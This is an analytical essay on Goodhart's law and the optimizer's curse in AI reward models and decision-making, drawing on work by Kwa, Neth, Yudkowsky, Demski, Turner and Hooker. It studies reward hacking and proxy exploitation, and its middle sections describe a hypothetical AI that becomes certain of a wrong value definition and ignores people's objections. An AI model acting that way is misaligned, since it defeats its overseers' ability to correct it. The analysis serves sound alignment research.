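Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that errors that are independent of true quality can cancel the whole benefit of selecting high-scoring answers. This happens when the errors have a heavy tail of a fairly regular kind and true quality has a sufficiently lighter tail. As the score required to keep an answer rises without limit, the average quality of the kept answers then approaches the average for all answers.

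To illustrate this, suppose quality follows a standard normal distribution. Integration by parts gives a convenient formula for any independent error:

average quality above threshold t = (density of scores at t) / (share of scores above t).

The table compares errors from a standard normal distribution with errors from a heavy-tailed t-distribution with three degrees of freedom.

| Keep only scores above | Average quality, normal errors | Average quality, heavy-tailed errors |
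|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 2.68 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 5.10 | 0.30 |

With heavy-tailed errors, quality peaks and then falls, even though the errors average zero for answers of every quality. About one answer in 900 scores above 10. An answer would almost never score that high through quality alone, because its quality would have to be many standard deviations above average, but errors of that size are not very rare. So nearly all the answers above 10 are ordinary ones that the reward model has scored far too high. Answers that score above 100 have an average quality of only 0.03.

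Kwa and colleagues also prove the opposite result for errors with sufficiently light tails. If these errors are independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, raising the threshold raises average quality without limit. The shape of the tail matters more here than the typical size of the errors.

They focused mainly on reinforcement learning, in which developers often penalize the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. If the scores have heavy tails, this penalty may not prevent the problem. Suppose the original scores have tails like those of the t-distribution above, and the model learns to give answers scoring above 1,000 once in every thousand replies. Its average score rises by about 1.5, but the KL divergence is only about 0.013, compared with 0.19 for choosing the better of two answers. The other 999 replies can be as good or bad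 as before.

Real reward models may not have such heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined scores from two of them, including one model's scores for 16,000 answers written by a language model, and found most of the results consistent with light tails. They also searched for sequences of words with extremely high scores and didn't find any high enough to cause this kind of failure. This is modest evidence because they could search only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, quality shouldn't fall at all, but it did in Gao and colleagues' experiment. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors weren't independent.

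### When the errors depend on quality

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption of independence and distinguishes three ways a proxy can fail under extreme selection.

In the *benign* case, the proxy becomes less informative among the selected options, but their average true value keeps rising. This happens when value and error are both normal and value varies more than error, even if the two are correlated. It also happens with the normal errors in the table above, which vary as much as quality does. There, the correlation between score and quality is 0.71 among all the answers but only 0.25 among the top thousandth. Those top answers still have an average quality of 2.4, so a developer would be wrong to abandon the reward model because the correlation fell.

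In the *weak* case, the average value of the selected options stays below a limit that is lower than the maximum, no matter how strong the selection is. With the heavy-tailed errors in the table, for example, average quality never gets much above 0.9.

In the *strong* case, selection drives the true value down to its minimum. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which value is never negative and averages 1, and the worst options tend to have the largest errors. If the chance of an error greater than x is 1/x², options scoring above 100 have an average value of about 0.0001. If the chance is 1/x³, their average value is about 0.000001. The lighter tail surprisingly leads to a lower average value at the same score, because an error of 100 is then so rare that it happens only to options that are almost worthless.

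If value and error are both normal but correlated, the expected value of an option is its score multiplied by

(variance of value + covariance) / (variance of score),

when all averages are zero. This can be negative if the errors are larger than the differences in value and tend to favour bad options. For example, with a variance of 1 for value, a variance of 4 for the errors and a covariance of −1.5, the multiplier is −0.25, so an answer with a score of 4 has an expected quality of −1. But this isn't the pattern in the experiments, because quality falls from the very first step of selection. A straight line can't rise and then fall, so correlated bell curves can't explain a peak.

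The errors can also depend on quality without being biased. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is standard normal, and the reward model makes no errors on answers more than one standard deviation above or below average. For the answers in between, its errors are normal, with a standard deviation of 2 if their figure of 4 is the variance. Answers scoring above 1 then have an average quality of 0.74, but those scoring above 4 average only 0.32, because most of them are middling answers with large positive errors. As the threshold rises further, the average eventually climbs back toward 1, the highest quality at which the reward model makes errors, although Kwa and colleagues state that it goes to zero. Their main point still holds, since even unbiased errors with light tails can limit what selection achieves.

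### How a proxy can fail without any noise

Some proxies are wrong in the same way every time. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) describes a treatment whose effect depends only on its intensity, which ranges from 0 to 1. An analyst using a simplified model chooses an intensity of 1. If the best intensity is really 0.8, with a benefit of 10, the model predicts a benefit of 9 at an intensity of 1, but the actual benefit there is zero. Choosing with half the data and checking with the other half, as in the online experiments and Double Q-learning, doesn't help here, because both estimates rely on the same mistaken model.

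A proxy can also leave out something important. In "Consequences of misaligned AI" (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell model the state of the world as a list of features, such as different people's well-being. Each feature has a lowest possible level, and raising any of them uses up limited resources. True value depends on all the features, but the proxy includes only some. Maximizing the proxy pushes every omitted feature down to its lowest level, because if one were higher, the agent could take resources from it and spend them on features the proxy includes.

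The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, illustrates the model with a world whose true value is the sum of happiness x and beauty y. Neither can be negative, and resources limit them to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best possible state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Now suppose an agent measures only happiness. If it starts with 3 of each, and gives up beauty only when it has to, the world changes like this:

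| Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.2 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The agent measures happiness perfectly, yet true value rises and then falls, as in the best-of-n experiments. At first the agent can use spare resources to increase happiness, but after that each increase takes away more beauty than the last. Shrinking the measurements of happiness can't help, because their order stays the same.

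Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried to identify when this kind of failure must occur. Their condition, which Neth calls Compactness, is that for every level of true value, the feasible states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set, ignoring the lower limits on the features. If this holds, maximizing any proxy that omits a feature can push true value below any given level, provided some omitted feature can go low enough.

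Neth objects first that omitted features may not be able to go low enough. If the agent in his example starts with 2 of each, true value rises from 4 to 4.25, so maximizing happiness leaves the world slightly better off even though the condition holds. He also objects that the condition excludes any measure of true value that has a lower limit. One could rescale true value to lie always between 0 and 1 without changing which states are better. The agent would do just as much harm, but the condition would no longer hold.

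Neth proposes two conditions of his own:

- *Minimal Balance*: every state with the highest achievable true value has at least one omitted feature above its lowest level.
- *Actual Balance*: at least one omitted feature is above its lowest level now, and every achievable state in which that feature is at its lowest level is worse than the present state.

If Minimal Balance holds, maximizing the proxy can't lead to the best possible state. If Actual Balance holds, maximizing the proxy eventually leaves the world worse than it started. In the example, Minimal Balance holds for either starting point because the best state includes beauty. Actual Balance holds if the agent starts with 3 of each, because that starting world is worth 6 and a world without beauty is worth at most 4.25. It fails if the agent starts with 2 of each.

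Neither condition is guaranteed. If x and y can add up to at most 5 and true value is x + 2y, an agent that maximizes y alone reaches the best possible state, with a value of 10. Somebody who knew the true value would also neglect x entirely, because a unit of y is worth twice as much as a unit of x and uses up the same amount of the limit. Neth's conditions seem reasonable for a proxy that leaves out something people would miss badly, such as whether an answer is true. They are harder to check when nobody knows what the proxy has left out.

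His framework also shows when a better measure is worth a loss of value elsewhere. Maximizing happiness yields about 2.4 less value than the best possible state, so learning how to value beauty as well is worth a sacrifice of up to 2.4. Compared with leaving things alone, maximizing happiness loses 1.75 if the agent starts with 3 units each of happiness and beauty, but gains 0.25 if it starts with 2 of each.

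These results describe what happens when an agent maximizes a proxy completely, and Neth acknowledges that they don't show how soon the harm begins. Best-of-n can choose only from the answers the language model writes. If space spent on sounding confident leaves less for explanation, a reward model that gives confident answers higher scores can create the same trade-off, but when n is small, the language model may never write an answer with no explanation at all.

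A proxy that includes everything can fail too. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, consider a world with finitely many states, which people value on a scale from 0 to 1. If people don't value all the states equally and consider none of them perfect, a mistake about a single state can lead an agent to bring about the worst outcome. In their example, an agent controls two railway switches, which together have four possible settings. It values three of them exactly as people do, at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. The fourth makes two trains collide, which people value at 0 and the agent values at 1.

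This proves that such a mistake is possible, but not that training is likely to produce it. The harm it does also depends on how thoroughly the agent searches. Suppose a reward model has a similar blind spot and gives its highest score to a disastrous kind of answer that the language model writes once in a million attempts. Choosing the highest-scoring of 100 answers will then produce a disastrous one for about one question in 10,000, while choosing from a million answers will do so for about 63 per cent of questions.

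## Whether more computing removes the error for an AI that ranks every act

An AI that can choose among a million acts will probably also have far more computing to evaluate each one. If that made its estimates precise enough, a wider search would have almost no errors left to find. Whether this works depends on how fast the list of acts grows compared with the computing, and on how much of the error computing can remove.

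Arithmetic is seldom the main problem in estimating an act's value. GiveWell's difficulty with deworming was that it had only one long-term trial, and a faster computer would not have produced another. Some writers on machine ethics nevertheless expect a lot from more computing. According to an essay published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a machine could calculate the value of consequences more reliably and impartially than people. This would suit act consequentialism, the view that the right act is the available one with the best consequences.

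In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that would estimate how probable things are without pursuing any goals. Its training problem has a single best solution, so more computing should bring its answers closer to the correct probabilities. They are much less hopeful about AIs that do pursue goals, because more computing could amplify a small ambiguity in those AIs' instructions.

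An ideal Bayesian doesn't need precise estimates, because, as Dawid showed, correct shrinkage removes the average disappointment however many options there are. The *AISC team report*, by a group at the research programme AI Safety Camp, extends this reasoning to an AI that is unsure what people value. If the AI's beliefs captured all the available information about people's goals, it would anticipate overestimates as well as anyone with that information could.

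In *Goodness estimate biaser* (2016), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that greater intelligence can make the problem worse. The title is his term for anything likely to make an AI's plans systematically worse than the AI estimates. For example, programs do better on the data they learned from than on new data, because some of the patterns they learned were accidental. Yudkowsky expects the gap between the estimated and actual value of plans to widen as an AI gets smarter and searches a wider range of them.

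He calls the combination of the optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law "Goodhart's curse". An AI that powerfully maximizes an imperfect measure of what people value will tend to find the places where the measure is too high, even without intending to cheat anyone. In one of his examples, five acts each gain $10 and have estimates with noise of $2, while five others each lose $20 and have estimates with noise of $100. An AI that takes the estimates at face value and picks the highest will choose a losing act about nine times in ten.

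### Dividing the computing among more acts

A simple model can illustrate when a longer list helps. An AI ranks N acts whose true values follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation one. It estimates each act's value by simulating the consequences many times and averaging the results, and it divides its simulations equally among the acts.

Let C be the total number of simulations and s the noise variance of a single one. Each act gets C/N simulations, which leaves a noise variance of sN/C. Let b be the standard deviation of the *structural error*, meaning error from a wrong model of the world or a wrong definition of value, which more computing doesn't reduce. If all these errors are independent and follow bell curves,

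noise variance = sN/C + b².

Writing m(N) for the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, the shrinkage formula gives

true gain = m(N) / √(1 + noise variance)

overestimate = true gain × noise variance.

Suppose first that there is no structural error. A single simulation has noise with a standard deviation of 100, and the AI can afford either a million simulations or a hundred million:

| Number of acts | True gain, 1 million simulations | Overestimate | True gain, 100 million simulations | Overestimate |
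|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.47 | 0.15 | 1.54 | 0.00 |
| 50 | 1.84 | 0.92 | 2.24 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 9.8 | 3.09 | 0.31 |
| 100,000 | 0.14 | 139 | 1.32 | 13 |

With a million simulations, the AI does best when it considers about 50 acts. With 1,000 acts it gains only about half as much, although the best of the thousand is much better than the best of the fifty. Shrinkage would correct its forecast but would not change its choice, because every estimate is equally noisy.

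With a hundred million simulations, the best number of acts is about 2,000, which gives a true gain of 3.14 and an overestimate of 0.63. With a million simulations and 50 acts, the true gain is 1.84 and the overestimate 0.92. So an AI that splits extra computing between considering more acts and evaluating each one better can gain more and overestimate less.

Keeping the list that short may be hard if the AI ranks every possible plan. With ten choices at each step, there are 1,000 three-step plans and a million six-step plans. Evaluating all the six-step plans as precisely as the three-step ones would take 1,000 times as much computing.

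A sensible AI would instead spend more of its computing on the acts that look promising. Suppose it has a million simulations and 1,000 acts. It divides half the simulations among all the acts, then spends the other half on the 50 that look best. Its true gain is then about 2.0, twice what it gets from equal division and slightly more than it gets from considering only 50 acts from the start. Firms do the same when they screen many proposals briefly and study a few in depth. An AI that knows how noisy its estimates are need not do worse with a longer list, since it can always ignore part of it.

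### What unlimited computing leaves behind

Unlimited computing would remove the simulation noise but leave the structural error. If b is 0.5, going from 30 acts to a million raises the overestimate from 0.46 to 1.09, but it also raises the true gain from 1.83 to 4.35, so the AI is much better off despite the larger overestimate.

The size of the structural error can still matter more than the number of acts ranked. If b is 2.5, an AI that ranks a million acts with unlimited computing gains only 1.81, slightly less than an AI with a b of 0.5 gains from ranking 30. The first AI's estimate for the act it chooses would also be about 11 too high.

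The measure of happiness without beauty had a structural error because it left something out, but Neth points out that a proxy can also include the right features and give them the wrong weights. Someone who doesn't know how much happiness should count relative to beauty might just add the two. The AI could then measure both perfectly, calculate the total correctly, and still prefer the wrong act.

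The model favors the AI by assuming that structural errors follow a bell curve and are unrelated to an act's true value. If either assumption fails, a wider search can lower the quality of the chosen act, as it can with best-of-n. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows this for heavy-tailed errors.

### A raffle in which more prizes make the winner worse off

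More options can lower the result even with ordinary bell-curve errors, if the added options are both worse and harder to judge. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, gives the example of a raffle winner who can choose between a book and a number of widgets. The book is worth 10, and her estimate of it has noise of 1. Each widget is worth 1, but her estimates of the widgets have noise of 4. If she takes the prize with the highest estimate, the results are:

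| Number of widgets | Chance that she picks a widget | Average value of her prize |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 9.9 |
| 10 | 13% | 8.8 |
| 100 | 68% | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 1.0 |

The speculative charities had noisier estimates than the grounded ones but were no worse on average, so a speculative charity with a lucky estimate might still be a good one. In the raffle, each extra widget gives her another chance to make a mistake without any chance of a better prize.

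An AI that searches increasingly strange plans could easily be in this position. It might have good evidence about ordinary acts and very little about the strange ones, most of which would achieve nothing. But this is an assumption about the additional plans. If a few of them were worth 50, a wider search would look much better.

### How many acts is a thousand versions of one act?

An AI that distinguishes acts very finely might compare giving $1,000 to a charity with giving $1,001, or with giving the $1,000 a minute later. This makes the list of acts enormous, but the estimates for these versions share most of their errors, because a mistake about the charity affects all of them.

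Suppose there are 30 kinds of act, each with 1,000 versions, and the structural error is 0.5 as before. Versions of the same kind differ only a tenth as much as the kinds do, in both true value and error. Considering all 30,000 versions instead of one of each kind raises the overestimate from 0.46 to 0.53 and the true gain from 1.83 to 2.12. If the 30,000 acts were unrelated, the overestimate would be 0.92 and the true gain 3.68. So in this case, fine distinctions add little to either the overestimate or the gain.

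The versions don't always share their errors. A reward model might give different scores to a thousand equally good wordings of the same answer. Suppose the 30 kinds have no shared error, but each version's score has independent noise of 0.5. The highest of a thousand such errors averages 1.62, so choosing the top version overestimates its value by about 1.7. The true gain is still 2.01, higher than the 1.83 from scoring one version of each kind, because the highest error is nearly the same for every kind and so has little effect on their ranking. Averaging the thousand scores for each kind would be better still, because it would remove almost all the noise.

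The error becomes a problem when some acts have more versions than others. Suppose one act has only one version, and another has a thousand equally good versions, each one unit worse than the first. With the same noise, the AI will pick the better act only about one time in eight. It will usually prefer the act it can describe in the most ways, unless it recognises that the thousand descriptions refer to essentially the same act.

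### Yudkowsky's ways of escaping the curse

Yudkowsky gives four conditions, any one of which would let an AI choose well from a very large range of plans:

- It has a good prior and knows how noisy its estimates are.
- Its estimates are very precise.
- Its errors are mostly shared by all the plans.
- The best plans are better than the rest by more than the uncertainty in the estimates.

More computing can help with the second condition, but only for the part of the error that isn't structural. The third condition protects only the choice among plans, as it did with the plans for one oil field.

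In Smith and Winkler's corrected figures, an agent picks the best of three options 98 per cent of the time when the gaps between them are three times the noise. The same lead may be too small for a long list. If one act is ahead of 1,000 rivals of equal value by three times the noise, the AI will pick it only about 41 per cent of the time, and against a million rivals only 3 or 4 per cent. But the necessary lead grows slowly with the number of rivals. With a lead of seven times the noise, the AI would again pick the best act 98 per cent of the time, even against a million rivals.

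A comment on Yudkowsky's argument, *On "Conditions for Goodhart's curse"*, describes a case in which no such lead is possible. If value has an upper limit and the noise has none, the options with the highest estimates in a large enough search will be the ones with the most extreme noise. The top estimate is then useless as a forecast, but the choice isn't always bad. If the noise follows a bell curve and doesn't depend on value, the chosen option's true value still rises toward the limit as the search widens.

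Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody had convincingly worked out exactly when Goodhart's curse applies. As a clue, he notes that an AI that maximized smiles might fill the world with tiny smiling faces, which would contain almost no happiness, but an AI that maximized people's happiness would produce more smiles than usual. So one has to know what happens to each quantity when somebody maximizes the other, not just that the two go together.

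### When the search finds mistakes in the prior

The first condition is a good prior. Suppose the raffle winner is an AI that shrinks its estimates. Its prior for every prize has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, and it knows how noisy each estimate is. The weight α is 0.9 for the book and 0.36 for a widget. An estimate of 10 for the book shrinks to 9.1, and a widget would need an estimate of 23.5 to shrink to the same value. With 100 widgets, the AI makes the wrong choice less than once in 10,000 raffles.

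With a million widgets, the AI makes the wrong choice about 13 per cent of the time. The widgets are all worth exactly 1, but the prior implies that a few in a million are worth 14 or more, so the AI readily mistakes one for a good widget. This error hardly matters in a small search but can decide the outcome of a large one. Yudkowsky made this objection to Smith and Winkler's remedy, predicting that a very wide search would find any large flaws in the prior or in the estimated noise.

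In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, withdraws his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning defeats the regressional kind of Goodhart's law, because it does so only if the prior is right. He argues that an agent needs *calibration*, which means that nobody could improve its estimates by systematically raising or lowering them according to how high they are. Bayesian reasoning doesn't guarantee calibration and isn't required for it.

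The AI in the raffle could discover its mistake. It expects the widgets' estimates to have a standard deviation of 5, because its prior variance of 9 and the noise variance of 16 add up to 25. The actual standard deviation is 4, all of it from noise. With a million widgets, the AI would have overwhelming evidence that they don't differ. If it could change its prior in response, it would stop picking them.

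Whether the AI can remove the error depends on which priors it can consider. If it can consider only standard deviations of 2 or more, it will settle on 2 and continue to believe in valuable widgets. Guarantees for Bayesian learning often require *realizability*, the assumption that at least one of the agent's hypotheses is true. Demski thinks this is unrealistic for an AI acting in the real world, because the AI is a small part of a world much more complicated than any model it can hold.

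Calibration also comes from experience, so it offers little protection for kinds of acts the agent has rarely or never tried. The *AISC team report* similarly argues that the acts with the best estimates tend to be unlike those for which the designers have plenty of data, so the AI has to rely on its prior where nobody has been able to check it. Even if the designers had the right prior, exact calculation could require too much computing.

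### Averaging over several definitions of value

An AI could also be uncertain about the definition of value. Stuart Armstrong proposed that it give some probability to every plausible definition and maximize the average. In reply, Demski doubts that a mixture of slightly wrong definitions is much safer than one of them. The mixture may encourage the AI to hedge, but only weakly.

Suppose an AI considers five definitions equally likely, and exactly one is right. Each scores acts from 0 to 1. One act scores 0.75 under all five. Another scores 1 under the four wrong definitions and 0 under the right one. The second act has the higher average, 0.8, so the AI chooses it even though it is worth nothing. More computing would only help the AI find such acts. Demski notes that the right definition needs a weight of more than one half to be guaranteed any influence on the choice.

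Armstrong replied in the comments that this worst case assumes value rises roughly in proportion to the resources devoted to it. The mixture would be much safer if people would suffer steep losses when something important was missing, and the AI knew this. In the example, if the right definition gave the second act −5 instead of 0, its average would fall to −0.2 and the AI would choose the first act. Armstrong agreed that the mixture must include the right definition, and thought designers could arrange this by defining people's preferences as the result of a specified process.

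Demski was reluctant to build in that kind of assumption about resources. He hoped instead that definitions learned from the same evidence would largely agree, which would make it hard to satisfy most of them while violating one badly. That seems plausible for familiar acts, since a definition under which theft is acceptable would fit the evidence poorly. The definitions are less likely to agree about acts unlike anything in the evidence, and a wide search will include many of those.

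### When the AI becomes certain of the wrong target

Yudkowsky's answer to the Bayesian proposal distinguishes among the AI's current estimate of value, the formal target its designers told it to estimate, and what people really value. As the AI learns and calculates more, its estimate approaches the target. This removes the errors that come from misunderstanding the target, but not any difference between the target and what people value.

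He imagines designers who define human values by some property of human brains. While the AI knows little about brains, it treats people's behaviour as evidence about that property, so it listens when they tell it not to kill the cat. Later it scans a brain in detail and finds that, according to the definition, the best thing it can do is give everyone heroin. People shout at it to stop, but it already knows everything about brains that is relevant to the definition, so it learns nothing from their shouting. The definition was wrong from the start, and people were protected from it only while the AI still needed their behaviour as evidence.

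The computing model shows a milder version of this. Suppose there are a million acts and b is 0.5, but the AI allows only for simulation noise when it shrinks its estimates. If the simulation noise has a variance of 1, the AI expects 3.65 from the top act and gets 3.24. Unlimited computing removes the simulation noise, so the AI stops shrinking its estimates, expects 5.44 and gets 4.35. It chooses a better act, but its overestimate grows from 0.41 to 1.09.

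Disappointment doesn't necessarily mean a worse choice. A reader of a LessWrong post on Goodhart's curse imagined an AI that could tell which of two acts was better but not how good either was. It could never be disappointed, but it would make the same choices as an otherwise identical AI that forecast values, and a wrong definition of value would do just as much damage. The problem in the heroin example is that the AI ranks the acts wrongly and stops treating objections as evidence.

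Designers can try to keep the AI uncertain about what they want. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) proposed that an AI should treat the goal its designers write down as evidence of what they want, and interpret it in light of the situations they had in mind at the time. For example, a robot shouldn't assume that instructions written for one kind of terrain are right for another. This is a sensible way to handle goals written for a few cases. But the designers still have to specify how the AI should infer what they want, and Yudkowsky's argument applies to mistakes in that specification too.

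He also doesn't think it would be enough to give the AI a target it could never be certain about. If no evidence could reduce its uncertainty, people's objections couldn't either, and it would again ignore them. If it were cautious enough to avoid every act that might be seriously wrong, it might never act. Its programmers would then be tempted to make exceptions for cases that seemed safe, and a powerful search could find the flaws in those exceptions.

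These arguments show how a safeguard could fail, but not how large the remaining errors would be, or that a search would reach a disastrous one before people noticed. In the heroin example, the AI goes from uncertainty to a complete and mistaken answer with no stage at which its designers could see and correct the error. If the AI took years to learn about brains and its designers could see its conclusions, they might have many chances to correct it.

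### Which errors remain after training

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that some error will always remain in general-purpose AI systems, even if the designers specify the goal perfectly. They divide it into three parts:

- *Approximation error*: no model of the chosen size and type can represent the ideal behaviour exactly.
- *Estimation error*: the training data are only a finite and imperfect sample of the situations the system will meet.
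- *Optimization error*: training stops before it finds the best version of the model for those data.

None of the three can be negative, so they can't cancel out, and the system meets its objective perfectly only if all of them are zero. More computing can reduce the first by allowing a larger model, and the third by allowing longer training. It reduces the second much less. Maier and colleagues mention a program that learned to associate insects with leaves because the insects in its training photographs were usually on plants. Training it longer on the same photographs wouldn't teach it what an insect looks like on a kitchen floor.

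A powerful system can also create new errors by changing the world it learned about. A program that recommends videos may alter what its users like, so the data it learned from no longer describe them. Maier and colleagues expect this effect to grow with the system's influence. If so, structural error could increase as the AI became more capable, whereas in the model it is a fixed b.

They conclude from these errors, and from the difficulty of writing down what people want, that strong Goodhart effects are a plausible default for general-purpose AI. They also argue that developers should limit optimization because nobody can tell in advance when more of it will become harmful.

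The first conclusion is stronger than their evidence supports. An error can be nonzero without being harmful, and with a b of 0.5 the model's AI kept gaining as the number of acts rose to a million. They reply, in effect, that nobody knows what the errors look like at the extremes, and that people's goals are complicated enough for a measure to go wrong in many ways.

The second is more convincing, at least for acts whose results nobody can check in time. Gao and colleagues could find the peak because they had a gold model. For an act that affects the next fifty years, developers would have to choose a limit without seeing the curve, and could set it too low as well as too high.

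### Does a capable AI need to rank every plan?

Turner thinks the worst form of the problem comes from a bad design. In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022), he and Garrett Baker compare two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One cares only about doing what she would rate as hard work, while the other cares about working hard. When they are young, they behave similarly. As the first child gets cleverer, he notices that his mother unconsciously gives higher ratings to plans that involve the gym teacher, whom she finds attractive, so he spends more time near the teacher and less on his work. The second child could notice the same flaw in her judgment, but he would have no reason to exploit it.

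Turner and Baker argue that ranking every possible plan by its score is a mistake for a similar reason. However good the scoring method is, the complete list will include the plans that the method overrates most. A commenter adds that such an AI predicts the results of carrying out each plan, but never the results of using a particular method to find plans. If it did, it would predict that an exhaustive search would produce a plan that only looked good, and would search in some other way.

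In a separate dialogue with an imaginary Yudkowsky, Turner applies the argument to himself. He cares about his brother, though surely imperfectly. If every imperfection became disastrous with enough intelligence, a much more intelligent Turner would ruin his brother's life, and he is confident that he wouldn't. He would avoid changes to himself that he expected to harm his brother, and he wouldn't rate a trillion plans and carry out the highest-rated one. Turner has since called this presentation somewhat confused. The example is a fair objection to the claim that any imperfection must be disastrous, but his confidence about what he would do with vastly greater intelligence is weak evidence about an AI with different origins.

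His reply works best against errors that the AI has some reason to expect. An AI that knows its simulations are noisy can screen a thousand acts and study fifty, or decline to consider plans that it can't judge. A mistake in its own idea of value is harder to avoid. As a critic pointed out in the discussion that followed, the AI itself decides which plans count as errors, and a plan that horrifies its programmers may look to the AI like a clever solution.

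Another critic asked why the good plans in a longer list wouldn't make up for the misleading ones. They do in the computing model when b is 0.5, but not in the raffle, where all the additional prizes are widgets. However, an AI that had already unwrapped a few widgets and found each worth 1 could take the book without looking at the rest.

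## Following a rule or taking the act that looks best

An agent can aim at the best consequences without ranking every available act. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, distinguish a *criterion of rightness*, an account of what makes an act right, from a *decision procedure*, the method an agent uses to choose. Act consequentialism supplies a criterion, but it doesn't follow that people should try to calculate which act has the best consequences.

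Ord (2005), in *Consequentialism and decision procedures*, discusses the charge that consequentialism defeats itself because people who try to apply it may predictably do worse than if they had followed some other moral theory. Many consequentialists reply that people should decide in whatever way leads to the best outcome. Ord notes that most texts mention this reply only briefly, although it may imply that a consequentialist should give up calculation altogether.

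Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, explains why calculating expected values is usually a bad procedure. People may not know what they could do, what might result, how good that would be or how likely it is, and finding out can take more time and effort than it is worth. Someone who spends months comparing two cheap bicycles, and walks to work in the meantime, loses more than they could gain by picking the better one. People also make mistakes when they hurry, and they underestimate how much acts that benefit themselves harm others. And if everyone expected others to lie or steal whenever they calculated that it was best, nobody could trust anyone. According to Hooker, virtually all consequentialists therefore recommend rules against assault, theft, lying and promise-breaking. He adds duties to family, friends and people in general, and an overriding rule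 to prevent disasters.

The optimizer's curse is a further reason to follow a rule rather than take the act that looks best, and it applies even to people who are neither hasty nor selfish. It is a problem for the decision procedure but doesn't affect the criterion of rightness, because an act's true value doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of it.

Hooker mentions a version of the criterion in which expected value depends on the agent's own beliefs about what is likely. If she knows that her estimates are noisy, those beliefs include beliefs about the noise, and the expected values that follow from all of them are the shrunken ones. If the criterion used only her raw estimates, it would count as right acts that she should expect to disappoint her.

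### Ten departures from a well-tested rule

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a woman has a rule, such as never lying to her employer, and knows from long experience the value of following it, which we set to zero. She then thinks of ten ways to depart from the rule. The true gains from departures follow a bell curve with a mean of −1 and a variance of 1, so about one departure in six is better than the rule. Her estimates of these gains are unbiased, with a noise variance of 4, and all the gains and errors are independent.

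The shrinkage formula gives α = 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. A departure with an estimated gain of V therefore has an expected true gain of

0.2V + 0.8 × (−1) = 0.2V − 0.8,

which is positive only if V is greater than 4.

Her estimates have a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, so the highest of the ten averages −1 + 1.54 × √5, or about 2.44. The true gain from that departure averages 0.2 × 2.44 − 0.8, or about −0.3, so a face-value maximizer expects to gain 2.44 but loses 0.3 on average. She would do better to follow the rule, but she departs from it whenever at least one of the ten estimates is above zero, which happens 98 per cent of the time.

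The best possible use of her estimates is to depart from the rule only when the top one exceeds 4. She then departs about 12 per cent of the time and does only 0.02 better per decision, on average, than if she never departed.

Yet in 82 per cent of these decisions, at least one of the ten departures really is better than the rule. By the act consequentialist's criterion, a strict rule-follower therefore does the wrong thing most of the time, even though her procedure is very nearly the best she has. Hooker makes a similar point by comparing two procedures that each lead to a thousand acts. The first produces 990 of the best possible acts and 10 disasters, while every act the second produces is slightly worse than the best. The second may do far more good, even though none of its acts is right by that criterion.

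Hooker thinks this gap between criterion and procedure creates a problem about blame. Act consequentialists usually say that people should blame someone only if blaming her does the most good. They might then have to recommend blaming a person who used the recommended procedure and did the right act, which Hooker finds extremely counterintuitive. He prefers *rule consequentialism*, the view that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by the rules whose widespread acceptance would have the greatest expected value. The curse doesn't help settle this dispute, because it concerns only the procedure, and both sides recommend much the same one.

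The damage can occur even when the woman considers only one departure at a time. *The optimizer's curse* notes that Smith and Winkler studied a choice among many options, while Gelman and his co-authors studied many choices between two options. Suppose she considers one departure on each of a hundred occasions and departs whenever its estimated gain is positive. She will depart about 33 times, expecting to gain 48 in total, but will lose about 17.

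### When she should break the rule

In general, a departure is worthwhile only if its estimated gain exceeds

average loss from departing × noise variance / variance of true gains.

In the example, the average loss and the variance of true gains are both 1, so the bar equals the noise variance. With ten departures, the averages are:

| Noise variance | Bar | Highest estimate | True gain of that departure | Gain if she departs only above the bar |
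|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.18 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.44 | −0.31 | 0.02 |
| 16 | 16 | 5.35 | −0.63 | 0.00 |

When the noise variance is 0.25, someone who always follows the rule gives up 0.44 per decision and does worse than even someone who takes the estimates at face value and picks the highest. Once the variance passes about 1.4, departing from the rule to take the act with the highest estimate is worse, on average, than following the rule.

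Some departures from the rule are worth making even when the estimates are noisy. If the noise variance is 4 and a departure has an estimated gain of 6, its expected true gain is 0.4. The woman should then break the rule, even though there is about a one in three chance that this will turn out to be a mistake.

The optimizer's curse is a reason to require stronger evidence for breaking a rule when estimates are noisier, but not a reason to follow rules as such. A commenter on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* imagined a contest between an executive who trusts common sense and an analyst who trusts formal estimates. He pointed out that either can win, depending on how much the options really differ and how informative the estimates are.

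Hooker's rule about preventing disasters also sets a kind of threshold, since it allows a lie only when a great deal is at stake. But the claim that a lie would prevent a disaster may be a wild guess. If the noise variance is 16, a departure with an estimated gain of 10 still has an expected true gain of about −0.35.

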